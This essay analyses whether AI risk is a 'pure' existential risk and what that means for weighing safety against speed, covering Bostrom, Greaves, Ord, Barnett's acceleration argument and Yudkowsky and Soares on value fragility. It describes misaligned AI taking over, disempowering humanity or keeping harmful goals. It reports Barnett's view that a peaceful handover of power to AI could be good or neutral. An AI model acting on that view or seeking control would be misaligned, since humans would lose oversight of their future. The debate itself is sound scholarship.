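# Is AI Risk a Pure Existential Risk? What the Answer Changes About Priorities

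## What a pure existential risk is

An existential risk is a risk of the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The textbook example is a giant asteroid on course for the Earth. Another example is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what their makers or humanity intended) gain lasting control of the future against human wishes. Writers on the subject usually list the two together, but their outcomes could differ greatly. An asteroid big enough to end all complex life would leave nobody to build anything afterwards, whereas after a takeover, AI systems with goals of their own might still run a civilisation that spreads to other stars and lasts for billions of years.

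The asteroid is a *pure* existential risk because it threatens only whether there will be a civilisation producing value, not what that civilisation would value. The AI takeover just described is non-pure because it changes who controls the future and what they want. This distinction matters for priorities because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2003) argument for putting safety ahead of speed, which compares a future in which a civilisation settles space with one in which none does. The writer Matthew Barnett has used the distinction to claim that the argument does not carry over to AI without further premises.

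### The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom begins by estimating how many lives are lost by waiting to use the stars' energy. Stars are already burning, and the energy they release before a civilisation reaches them is gone for good. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star's energy could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could therefore run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds at a time, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer every second.

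For readers who doubt that simulated minds should count, Bostrom gives a second estimate that includes only biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. The two estimates are sixteen orders of magnitude apart, but his argument only requires both to be huge. He also assumes that the lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions.

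For someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, whether colonisation happens matters more than how soon. Speed does matter, since even on the cautious count, starting one second earlier would add over ten trillion lives, which few charities could match. But a ten-year delay loses only ten years out of a period of billions, while extinction loses the entire period. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

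A short calculation shows what horizon lies behind that rate. Suppose that a colonised supercluster produces value at a steady rate for *T* years and then stops. A delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the total. A cut of Δ*p* in the probability of catastrophe gains the fraction Δ*p* in expectation, provided that a catastrophe would leave nothing. The loss and the gain balance when

*d* = Δ*p* × *T*

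If Δ*p* = 0.01 and *d* = 10 million years, *T* is one billion years. Bostrom puts the lifespan of galaxies in the billions of years, so his "over 10 million" is on the low side. The formula is also based on the assumption that survival is already nearly certain. If the chance of survival were one half, the same one-point increase would justify a delay of almost 20 million years, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives.

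The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* (2023) uses a longer horizon. It starts from the age of the universe, about 10 billion years, and infers that a year's delay should lose no more than about one part in 10 billion of attainable value. A decade of delay then loses about a billionth, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much. By this estimate, one percentage point of risk would be worth 100 million years of delay, ten times Bostrom's figure. The difference between the two figures doesn't matter in practice, because the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades.

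The condition that a catastrophe would leave nothing matters much more. Bostrom concludes that even the slightest effect on the probability of "eventual colonization" outweighs any effect on its date. An asteroid strike lowers that probability, but an AI takeover followed by expansion into space does not, and might even raise it. The argument therefore applies to such a takeover only with an added claim about the value of what the AI systems would build. The usual definitions of existential risk leave room for that claim.

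### Whose extinction, and what potential?

Bostrom took his 2003 wording from his own earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), which applied the term to cases where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he was writing of "premature" extinction and the destruction of life's potential for "desirable future development". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, keeps the later wording.

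Both additions matter. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so only an early end can be a catastrophe in a sense relevant to decisions. The word "desirable" makes explicit that the definition depends on values. A civilisation could survive and fill the galaxy and still be the result of an existential catastrophe, if what it grew into was hardly worth having.

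Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He does not intend "humanity" to be narrower than "Earth-originating intelligent life", and asks readers to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Bostrom writes that if our species evolved or modified itself until it was no longer *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe, because what we have reason to value does not depend on that biological category. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes both passages.

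An AI system made on Earth is Earth-originating, and it may well be intelligent. Bostrom counts simulated minds among the lives lost to delay, so he cannot consistently deny that such a system is life because it is not biological. Suppose AI systems kill every human being and go on to build a civilisation full of flourishing minds. Intelligent life from Earth would not have gone extinct, and much of its potential for desirable development might be intact. On Bostrom's wording, this need not be an existential catastrophe, though it would be terrible for the people who died. This is an inference from his wording, since his own illustration has humans changing themselves rather than being killed by a rival.

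Greaves writes that if AI replaced humans as the dominant kind of being on Earth, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI had the properties that make humans special. She takes these to be intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experience and so for well-being). She adds in a footnote that even replacement by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe, if that AI went on to create large numbers of beings whose lives went well.

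Ord's condition is a little different. He singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can therefore push the world towards what is best. A civilisation of contented AI systems with no interest in moral argument would meet Greaves's condition, but it is unclear whether it would meet Ord's. On any of these definitions, we can't tell whether a given AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe without judging how good the resulting future would be, whereas an asteroid that ends all complex life leaves no such future to judge.

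### Sorting risks by two questions

An existential risk is pure if it changes only whether a lasting civilisation exists. A risk that changes what the civilisation values is non-pure, even if it also changes whether the civilisation exists. Under these definitions, five outcomes are classified as follows.

| Outcome | Changes whether a lasting civilisation exists? | Changes what it values? | Kind |
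|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid ends all complex life | Yes | No | Pure |
| An engineered pandemic kills everyone | Yes | No | Pure |
| AI kills everyone and then stops working | Yes | No | Pure |
| AI takes over and expands into space | No | Yes | Non-pure |
| A human dictatorship becomes permanent | No | Yes | Non-pure |

Whether some of these risks are pure depends on the details. A pandemic might leave survivors who never rise above subsistence level, which is one of Greaves's examples of a catastrophe without extinction. The damage would still lie in the absence of a civilisation, so the risk would still be close to pure. If the survivors rebuilt civilisation with quite different values, the risk would be partly non-pure.

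Whether a risk is pure depends on what happens after the catastrophe. If a misaligned AI kills everyone and then breaks down, the result for the long-term future is the same as if an asteroid had killed them. Bostrom's 2002 classification lists AI in two places for a related reason. His "bangs", or sudden extinctions, include a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it. His "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, include a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

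The calculator case is hard to classify as an extinction, because the machine keeps running and is itself an intelligence that came from Earth. Judged by the two questions, it looks more like a non-pure risk with a worthless outcome, so calling a risk non-pure doesn't establish how bad it is.

Permanent dictatorship is on the list because it involves no change of species. Bostrom counted a repressive world government among the shrieks, and in Ord's terms it would be an unrecoverable dystopia. But *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a stable dictatorship could turn out almost anywhere between the best possible future and the worst, depending on what the dictator wanted. It also describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people conserve giant pandas. Human survival is therefore a poor guide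 to whether an existential catastrophe has happened.

What we ordinarily call one risk can also span several rows of the table. "Misaligned AI" covers systems that kill everyone and then fail, systems that take over and expand, and cases in between. So the extent to which AI risk is pure depends partly on how likely each outcome is.

### Relative value

We can compare catastrophes that leave something behind with those that leave nothing by their *relative value*, *r*, which is the value of the future after the catastrophe divided by the value of the future without it. *r* is 0 if the catastrophe destroys everything of value, 1 if it makes no difference to the total, and negative if the result is worse than an empty universe, for instance because it contains more suffering than happiness. It could in principle exceed 1 if our successors created more value than we would have.

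If the future without catastrophe would be worth 100 units and an AI civilisation would be worth 40, then *r* is 0.4 and a takeover loses 60 units. Cutting the probability of takeover by one percentage point therefore gains 0.6 units in expectation, while the same cut in the probability of the asteroid gains 1 unit. The gain is proportional to 1 − *r*. Bostrom's exchange rate comes from setting *r* to 0, which is correct for the asteroid by definition but has to be argued for in the case of an AI takeover.

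Greaves offers a natural zero point for the scale, which is immediate, painless human extinction. She measures the value of humanity's future as the amount that such an extinction would remove, so she leaves out anything that would have happened regardless, such as the pleasures of aliens nobody ever meets. One candidate definition in her survey counts as an existential catastrophe any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of this value. In this report's terms, that means *r* is low or negative. She notes that this definition is difficult to apply because nobody could be certain at the time of a takeover that it would last, so nobody could know whether it was a catastrophe. For decisions made in advance, *r* has to be an expected value, the probability-weighted average over the ways an AI-run future might go.

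Not every lasting loss is a catastrophe. A change that left the future a tenth worse at every time would give a ratio of 0.9, which is hardly drastic, though a tenth of an astronomical quantity is still astronomical. The usual name for a lasting change in how good the future is at each time is a *trajectory change*. In *Beyond Existential Risk* the value of an action, compared with doing nothing useful, splits accordingly into two parts:

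(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if none occurs, *x* marks the action and *b* marks the baseline. The part with the change in *P* is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the part with the change in *K* is the benefit of making the surviving future better. This division does not match the one between pure and non-pure risks. Preventing a takeover that would lead to a worthless AI civilisation raises *P*, as deflecting an asteroid does, even though the takeover threatens the future by changing its values.

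### Total and person-affecting views

The value a person assigns to *r* depends on what they think makes a future good. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, no matter who has it. If AI systems can have well-being, theirs counts the same as anyone else's, so a total utilitarian has no reason to consider a future worse merely because no humans live in it. They may still expect such a future to contain less well-being or more suffering, but they would need to support that prediction separately.

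Bostrom first addressed his argument to total utilitarians, but he thought it applied much more widely. It also holds for someone who values meaningful relationships, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, provided that a good life does not matter less because many others also live well or because it is distant in time. Even these conditions can be relaxed somewhat. Valuing more than happiness barely changes the case for preventing extinction, but it can change *r* a great deal, because a civilisation of happy AI systems might have none of the relationships or beauty that such a person values.

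On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. Bostrom's argument about 10²⁹ lives a second is much weaker on this view, because people who never exist don't miss out on anything. He accepted this and concluded that speed and safety would then be competing priorities. Whether a risk is pure also matters much less. An asteroid that kills everyone and an AI that kills everyone do the same harm to the people alive at the time, whatever happens in the rest of the universe afterwards. An AI takeover that left those people healthy and comfortable might do them far less harm.

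## The case that AI risk is not pure and that safety does not automatically outrank speed

Barnett set out his argument in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, his page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them put AI safety ahead of *acceleration*, which means developing advanced AI sooner. Barnett wanted to know why so few had explored the opposite view. He has since developed the argument in longer posts, including *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). Longtermists think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

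### From replacement to the short term

Barnett accepts Bostrom's argument in the case of an asteroid, because deflecting one makes it more likely that anyone settles the universe at all. But he thinks preventing an AI takeover mostly changes who settles it.

Since total utilitarians have no basic reason to prefer one species to another, they can apply the astronomical waste argument to AI takeover only with the added premise that a future run by misaligned AI would be worth less than one run by humans. Barnett suggests that for preference utilitarians, who count satisfied desires rather than pleasure and suffering, it may not even matter whether the AI is conscious. (A critic answered that few of them would count desires nobody feels, since they would then have to respect an electron's "preference" for being near protons.)

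If safety research doesn't affect whether a civilisation exists, then on Barnett's account what it mainly affects is the values of the agents who come later. He thinks this influence may well *wash out*, or fade until the far future is no different in expectation. In that case it would be unfair to compare the hoped-for long-run benefits of safety with only the immediate benefits of speed. He lists both kinds of effect for both strategies:

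| Strategy | Short-term effect | Possible long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | AI systems are more likely to be kind to people alive now or soon | AI systems in the far future are more likely to share human values |
| Acceleration | Advanced technology reaches people sooner | A large population on low incomes is more likely than a small, rich one |

He finds both long-term effects very speculative, so he prefers to compare the short-term effects while keeping the long-term ones in mind. He does not strongly conclude from this comparison that safety research is better than acceleration.

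This result is fairly modest, and Barnett concedes that a utilitarian could argue consistently for delay, for example by giving reasons to think that AI systems would lack morally relevant consciousness or that misaligned ones would cause immense suffering. He also calls human extinction "very bad", though not the same as losing all value in the universe, and he thinks it would be a disaster above all for the people alive at the time. For their sake he supports useful alignment research, but he opposes slowing AI down.

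### Which claim follows from which

The argument contains three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI risk is not pure, that the burden of proof is on people who call AI-run futures worse, and that speed is competitive with safety as a priority.

The claim that AI risk is non-pure is the most secure, because it only requires that some AI takeovers would leave a lasting civilisation behind. Barnett thinks the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, including AI systems, is extremely unlikely over the next several decades. But Toby Tremlett, replying to him on the Forum, pointed out that people might misuse AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. AI risk is therefore probably a mixture of pure and non-pure risk, and Bostrom's argument still applies fully to the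 pure part.

For the non-pure part, Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and speed needs adjusting. If a takeover would leave a future of relative value *r*, the delay worth accepting for a cut of Δ*p* in its probability is

*d* = Δ*p* × (1 − *r*) × *T*

where *T* is again the time for which a settled universe would go on producing value. Suppose that *T* is one billion years and the cut is one percentage point. If *r* is 0, the cut is worth 10 million years of delay, as before. If an AI civilisation would be worth half as much as a human one, the cut is still worth 5 million years, and if *r* is 0.99 it is worth 100,000. The figure only falls to a decade when *r* reaches 0.999999. If *r* is above 1, a takeover would improve the future, and preventing one would do harm on the same enormous scale.

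So the non-purity of AI risk doesn't by itself make speed competitive. Denkenberger, another of Barnett's critics on the Forum, made essentially this objection in 2026: the argument works only if the two futures have almost exactly the same value, which is extremely unlikely. Non-purity also doesn't determine who has the burden of proof. The formula needs some value of *r*, and choosing 1 requires a reason just as much as choosing 0 does. Even if the defenders of safety had the burden of proof, their claim could be unproven and still probably true.

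Speed could compete with safety if the effects of a takeover wash out, because preventing one would then change the future for much less time than *T*. This premise depends on AI risk being non-pure, because any set of rulers may later lose power, whereas an empty universe stays empty unless intelligent life evolves again, which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks fairly likely within 300 million years.

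Someone who gives special weight to people alive now, and who thinks the risk from AI is low, could favour speed even if that risk were pure and AI threatened to leave nothing behind. In comments on the discussion site LessWrong, Barnett rejects any moral view on which 10²³ potential people make the living count for almost nothing, and says he would do so even if he thought acceleration more dangerous than he does. He admits that his own case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

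### Who has to prove what

Barnett complained that people had not argued for the missing premise, which was largely fair about the early discussion. He wrote that he had seen almost no detailed comparison of the long-term effects of safety and speed in the thread, and Greenblatt, who disagreed with him about much else, agreed that this seemed right. Will Aldred found it odd that an earlier essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, on whether a misaligned AI could be a "good successor", had led to so little discussion.

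But Barnett also makes a stronger claim, that we should suspend judgement because an AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than a human one and we have little information either way. A critic objected that "comparable moral value" is itself a very strong claim, and that calling the alternative speciesist doesn't shift the burden of proof. The critic seems right, because suspending judgement doesn't give us any particular expected value, and different assumptions that could all pass for ignorance would justify very different policies. If *r* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, it averages 1 and preventing a takeover is neutral. If an AI civilisation is equally likely to be ten times better or ten times worse than ours, *r* averages about 5 and preventing a takeover would be a terrible mistake. If nine out of ten possible AI civilisations are worthless and the tenth is worth double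 ours, *r* averages 0.2 and preventing a takeover is worthwhile.

Another critic used a toy model to argue that not knowing what an AI would value is a reason to favour whoever is in control now. In the model, there are a million possible values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, at equal weight. If humans stay in control, your value gets a thousandth of the total weight. If an AI instead draws *S* of the million values at random, yours has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being drawn and gets a weight of 1/*S* if it is. The *S* cancels, so its expected weight is one millionth. Keeping the existing values is therefore a thousand times better by your standards than a random draw, even without assuming that AI values are especially bad.

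Barnett answers that AI values won't be drawn at random. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing and select those that behave helpfully and kindly, so he expects them to pick up human ideas about what matters. He also doubts that an interest in creating happy lives is a rare accident of human history. Few humans are utilitarians, so he sees no sign that humans have an unusual amount of this interest, and other minds might have as much or more. He compares it to an interest in building pyramids. People today aren't obsessed with pyramids, so we would have no reason to expect AI systems to be less interested in them. The critic replies that AI systems probably would build fewer pyramids, because whatever led humans to build them may have no counterpart in AI. The same could be true of the pleasure, pain and empathy that help to explain why some humans are utilitarians. This is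 a disagreement about how AI systems will acquire values, and a rule about the burden of proof can't settle it.

Uncertainty may also be a reason to wait. Ben Millwood argued that we know humans are conscious and have the potential to be good, and that we should find out whether AI systems are worthy successors before power passes to them. Emre Kaplan added that the change would very likely be irreversible, so a 2 percent better chance of "utopia" rather than "mediocrity" matters far more than getting to utopia ten years sooner. This case for waiting depends on our learning something useful during the delay and on the people in charge acting on it, but it doesn't require anyone to show that *r* is below 1.

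Barnett doubts that they would. He cites factory farming, slavery and genocide as evidence of what humans do with power, and wants the comparison to use actual human nature, not an idealised version. Millwood expects humans to end factory farming and eventually do more good than harm, whereas a typical misaligned AI might seize power for some trivial purpose. Barnett concedes that he would value human control more if he expected wealth and technology to greatly improve human values without improving AI values in the same ways. He adds that similar reasoning would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution. Another commenter replies that caution might have been right at the time, even though things went well.

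### The charge of speciesism

Barnett suspects that people accept the missing premise because they are attached to the human species as a category. He calls this attachment *speciesist* because utilitarians in the tradition of Peter Singer, whom he describes as a founding father of effective altruism, treat species membership as morally irrelevant. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and seeing whether they then seem to favour an arbitrary group.

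Barnett distinguishes this attachment from concern for actual people, and illustrates the difference with two scenarios. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonise the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it. He is probably right, but this only shows that people care more about a century of happiness than about the species. Someone could make the same choice and still think human successors would be much better than AI ones.

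Barnett also polled his followers on Twitter about whom they would let into our world through a portal from another universe. Early results showed that they were much happier to admit humans like us than to admit people who cared only about their families, or people who cared only about making paperclips. He claimed that nobody could defend this choice without appealing to partiality towards humanity. A commenter replied with a different set of three societies:

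- humans who are very similar to us;
- humans whose genes make them care about nothing except the number of paperclips, however long they reflect;
- aliens who are extremely different from us but have similar ideas of pain, pleasure, altruism and morality, and think about them about as carefully as we do.

The commenter would be almost equally happy with the ordinary humans and the aliens, but quite unhappy with the human paperclip-makers. The commenter would prefer the aliens if they were considerably more altruistic than us, so it is hard to describe these views as a preference for a species.

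Barnett replied that the bias lies in assuming that humans, or evolved beings generally, are more thoughtful than the AI systems people will actually build. If he proposed aligning AI to his own friends because he considered them unusually thoughtful, we would call that partiality. This charge is different from speciesism. Someone who would welcome thoughtful aliens may be too pessimistic about AI, but that would be a factual mistake that evidence about AI systems could correct.

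Some people accept that they are partial. One commenter readily admitted that he valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed all of humanity. Barnett considers this position consistent but says it isn't impartial utilitarianism. His charge therefore applies only to people who claim to be impartial.

### Replacement by AI and replacement by children

Each generation of humans dies, and another takes over the world. Barnett calls everyone alive today "shumanity" and points out that shumanity and its particular values will disappear even if nothing goes wrong. He argues that, from an impartial point of view, being replaced by AI systems might not be much worse than being replaced by later humans, since in both cases everyone now alive dies and other minds carry on. He does not claim that it would be fine for AI to kill everyone.

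Unlike AI systems, children share genes and culture with their parents. They grow up among the people they will replace and learn from them what to care about, so parents can expect to share many of their values. One critic added that inheritance and other arrangements linking generations give us obligations to the next one, so we have no right to trade its influence away to AI systems.

Barnett answers that AI systems will inherit human culture too, through their training data. He adds that human values also change a great deal over time. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, so a utilitarian can't assume that later humans will keep it. He argues that someone who fears this drift should try to keep the present generation alive, and that faster medical progress from AI would help. The reply was that people who want their values to last would do far better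 to spread them, and that it would be strange for effective altruists to try to build their movement mainly by stopping its current members from dying.

The analogy corrects the assumption that today's values would last forever without an AI takeover. Human values would drift anyway, and since *r* compares an AI-run future with that alternative, any harm from the drift makes *r* higher. But the analogy doesn't show that a takeover would change values about as much as human drift would. That depends on how closely AI systems would resemble us in the respects that matter, which we can't infer from the fact that every generation dies.

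### The argument from large AI populations

Barnett also gives total utilitarians a positive reason to favour speed. They generally prefer a large population on low incomes to a small population on high ones, if all else is equal. If 100 units of income are shared equally and each being's well-being is the square root of its income, ten beings with 10 units each have a total well-being of about 32, while a hundred beings with 1 unit each have 100. Human population growth has slowed, and AI could remove this limit, so Barnett describes accelerating AI as a kind of "population accelerationism". Barnett is addressing people who accept total utilitarianism, though many people see this preference for larger populations as a reason to reject the theory.

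He thinks alignment might even make a large population less likely. Aligned AI would enrich a fairly small number of humans, whereas misaligned AI systems might multiply and need fewer resources each. Critics doubted that misalignment would lead to more AI minds, since that depends on the AI systems' goals. Humans who stayed in control could also choose to create very many AI minds.

A more basic problem is that acceleration makes AI populations arrive sooner without necessarily making them larger in the end. Greenblatt estimated the long-term gain from a year of acceleration at one ten-billionth of the available cosmic resources. Pablo, another Forum user, said that ensuring AI systems are sentient, or improving their expected well-being if they are, would apparently do far more good than hastening their arrival. A total utilitarian who cares about AI minds has good reason to take this argument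 seriously.

Barnett responded to Greenblatt by asking "Tiny compared to what?" He argued that a more valuable alternative would need lasting effects, and asked why those would last if the effects of acceleration didn't. He also argued that if people support larger populations now, large populations may be more likely in the very long run too. Pablo agreed that it's reasonable to assume by default that effects fade over time. But he thought the first generation to create human-level AI would have much more influence over the amount of artificial sentience a trillion years from now than, say, the millionth generation.

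Barnett's demand for equal treatment is fair, but it also weakens his own argument. If the effects of safety research and of support for larger populations both fade, the population argument gives no long-term reason for speed. The remaining reason is the benefit to people alive now or in the near future.

### The 2026 restatement

In January 2026 Barnett returned to the subject, relying less on utilitarian impartiality and more on the limits of prediction. He now calls an AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement" rather than an astronomical one. He argues that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions. He adds that even if AI systems had no moral value, defenders of delay would have to show that it puts the world on a permanently better course rather than merely postponing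 an AI-controlled world. Charlie Guthmann objected that Barnett can't claim ignorance of the harms and then treat the medical benefits as guaranteed.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because of the people who would die while waiting for better medicine. In practice, he favours speed because he thinks the risk is very low and doubts that a pause would reduce it much. In his view, aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that came up.

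The transition Barnett hopes for is also peaceful. On LessWrong, he distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems seize power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. He considers the violent kind morally bad and unlikely, and thinks the peaceful kind would probably be good or at least neutral. An argument that AI systems would be acceptable successors after a voluntary transfer does not show that systems that had killed or overpowered everyone who resisted would be acceptable too.

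Denkenberger objected that the two futures would almost certainly differ in value. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today might postpone the loss of human control only briefly, in astronomical terms, rather than secure that control for billions of years. If the postponement lasted a thousand years, *T* in the formula would be 1,000, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify at most ten years of delay, even if the AI-run future had no value.

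Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but said Barnett's reply treats this as certain. If preventing a takeover has a 1 percent chance of securing human control for good, *T* is a billion years, and *r* is 0, then cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify 100,000 years of delay. Denkenberger thinks the stakes remain astronomical even if eventual loss of control is 99.9999999 percent certain. That may be true if we count lives, since a billionth of an astronomical number can still be huge. But delay also means losing an astronomical number of lives, and at those odds the same cut in risk would justify less than four days of delay.

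## The case that misaligned AI would lose nearly all future value

Much of the dispute with Barnett would end if someone could show that *r*, the relative value of an AI-run future, is close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued for years that it probably is. They accept that a misaligned AI might spread across galaxies and last for billions of years, so the risk is not strictly pure. But they expect such a future to be worth about as much as empty space, which would make the risk almost pure in practice. If *r* were 0.01, Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and speed would fall by only one percent.

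Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by agents who have reliably inherited human morals in detail, including "metamorals", meaning roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. *Losing the Future*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it.

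Such a takeover could even be somewhat worse than an asteroid that wiped out humanity, because an AI that already controlled the stars would stop aliens, or any intelligent life that later evolved on Earth, from using them well.

The argument has four steps. Intelligence doesn't determine goals. Human values have many parts. A powerful AI whose goal lacks one of those parts can remove most of the future's value. And there is no reason to expect training to give an AI all of them.

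### Intelligence and goals

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is worth doing and then do it. They rely on the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, lists several versions of the hope, all of which they reject: that smart AI systems would be conscious and so care about joy and sorrow, that understanding other people's pain would make them empathetic, or that they would inevitably love novelty.

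Intelligence helps an agent predict the results of its actions, but doesn't determine which results it prefers. The standard example is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If it studied ethics and considered adopting human goals, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. An AI with human goals would make fewer, so the paperclip AI would keep its old goal, even if it could predict human moral judgements as well as any philosopher.

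The supplement's page on *Orthogonality* makes the same point with a species of intelligent birds who feel deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. Aliens who don't care about stones are pursuing different goals, not making a mistake about whether thirteen is a correct number.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, possible designs include both AI systems that make paperclips and ones that are nice, and the thesis doesn't imply which kind a researcher would want to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people jump from this claim to the much stronger one that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, and so that alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed. This criticism is fair if someone infers a low *r* from orthogonality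 alone, because the thesis only removes one reason to expect a high *r*.

### When one part is missing

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.

A simple model illustrates how leaving out one human value could lose most of the future's value. Suppose an AI can run a million hours of experience, and there are 10,000 kinds of experience, all about equally good. Suppose also that repetition counts for less by human standards, so that *n* hours of one kind are worth √*n*. The best plan by those standards is to run 100 hours of each kind. Each kind is then worth 10, and the whole future is worth 100,000. An AI that shares all our values except the taste for variety counts *n* hours as worth *n*, so it spends all million hours on whichever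 kind is slightly better than the rest. By human standards, the result is worth √1,000,000, or 1,000, so *r* is 0.01.

The loss depends on how much the AI controls. If it could run only one hour of experience, its choice would be as good as ours, but with a hundred hours it would achieve only a tenth of the possible value. A flaw that hardly matters in a weak system could therefore be disastrous after a takeover. But the model assumes that repetition loses value quickly, and someone who thinks a millionth happy hour is as good as the first would see no loss.

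Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent could find exploring useful without valuing novelty itself. He says most agents would explore only while they had a good enough chance of finding something better, and would then stick with the best option they had found. On his account, the human wish for a steady supply of new things for their own sake is an accident of how we evolved.

Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Its civilisation could have magnificent science and engineering, but *r* would be 0 on any view that places all value in conscious experience. He admits that he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible. A third mind has the feelings that people enjoy, but they aren't connected to anything real. It feels that it has helped a friend or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. People who think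 that only feelings matter would not mind this, so the example is less persuasive than the one without experience.

Yudkowsky claims that human value has more than one part whose loss alone would eliminate nearly all of the future's value, though he doesn't claim this is true of every part.

### What training would have to supply

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main reason to expect any particular feature in the distant future is that something wants it to be there. Humans would presumably choose a future with happiness in it. Developers produce AI systems mostly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it scores better on its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no law that makes this process tend to produce minds that want a happy universe.

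Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* explains that developers who reward good behaviour can't be sure which goal an AI has learned, because many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. For example, an AI rewarded for comforting people might learn to pursue their wellbeing, or it might learn to pursue hearing them say that they are well. Both goals lead to much the same behaviour in a conversation, but they would lead to very different futures if the AI could rearrange the world.

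Barnett answers that AI systems will pick up human ideas about what matters from human writing. This answer depends partly on the difference between understanding those ideas and caring about them. A commenter on one of Soares's posts noted that a system could understand human values deeply and correctly without sharing them. That is possible, but it doesn't show that training produces understanding without caring, and evidence from trained models could support or undermine that claim.

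Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that consciousness is unnecessary for efficient thought. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played by estimating its chances of winning, and they see no reason why it would have played better with pleasure and pain. A superintelligence that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if being conscious didn't serve its goals. They call this a guess. If forced to give a number, they would give "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness, and a still lower chance that it cares about happy experiences. This is much more tentative than Yudkowsky's 2009 claim.

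### Cosmopolitanism about value

*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also from the supplement, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humans needn't be. They care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and they think humanity should build superintelligence someday, once people understand it far better. They call this outlook cosmopolitan. On their view, someone who wants a universe full of strange and flourishing minds has as much reason to fear a takeover as someone who cares only about humans.

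Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, blames much of the disagreement on a misunderstanding. People think he wants AI to share his preference for vanilla ice cream. He actually wants it to share his wish that everyone, including aliens, should have ice cream they enjoy. He thinks even this generous wish is a human value, and that an AI won't acquire it automatically.

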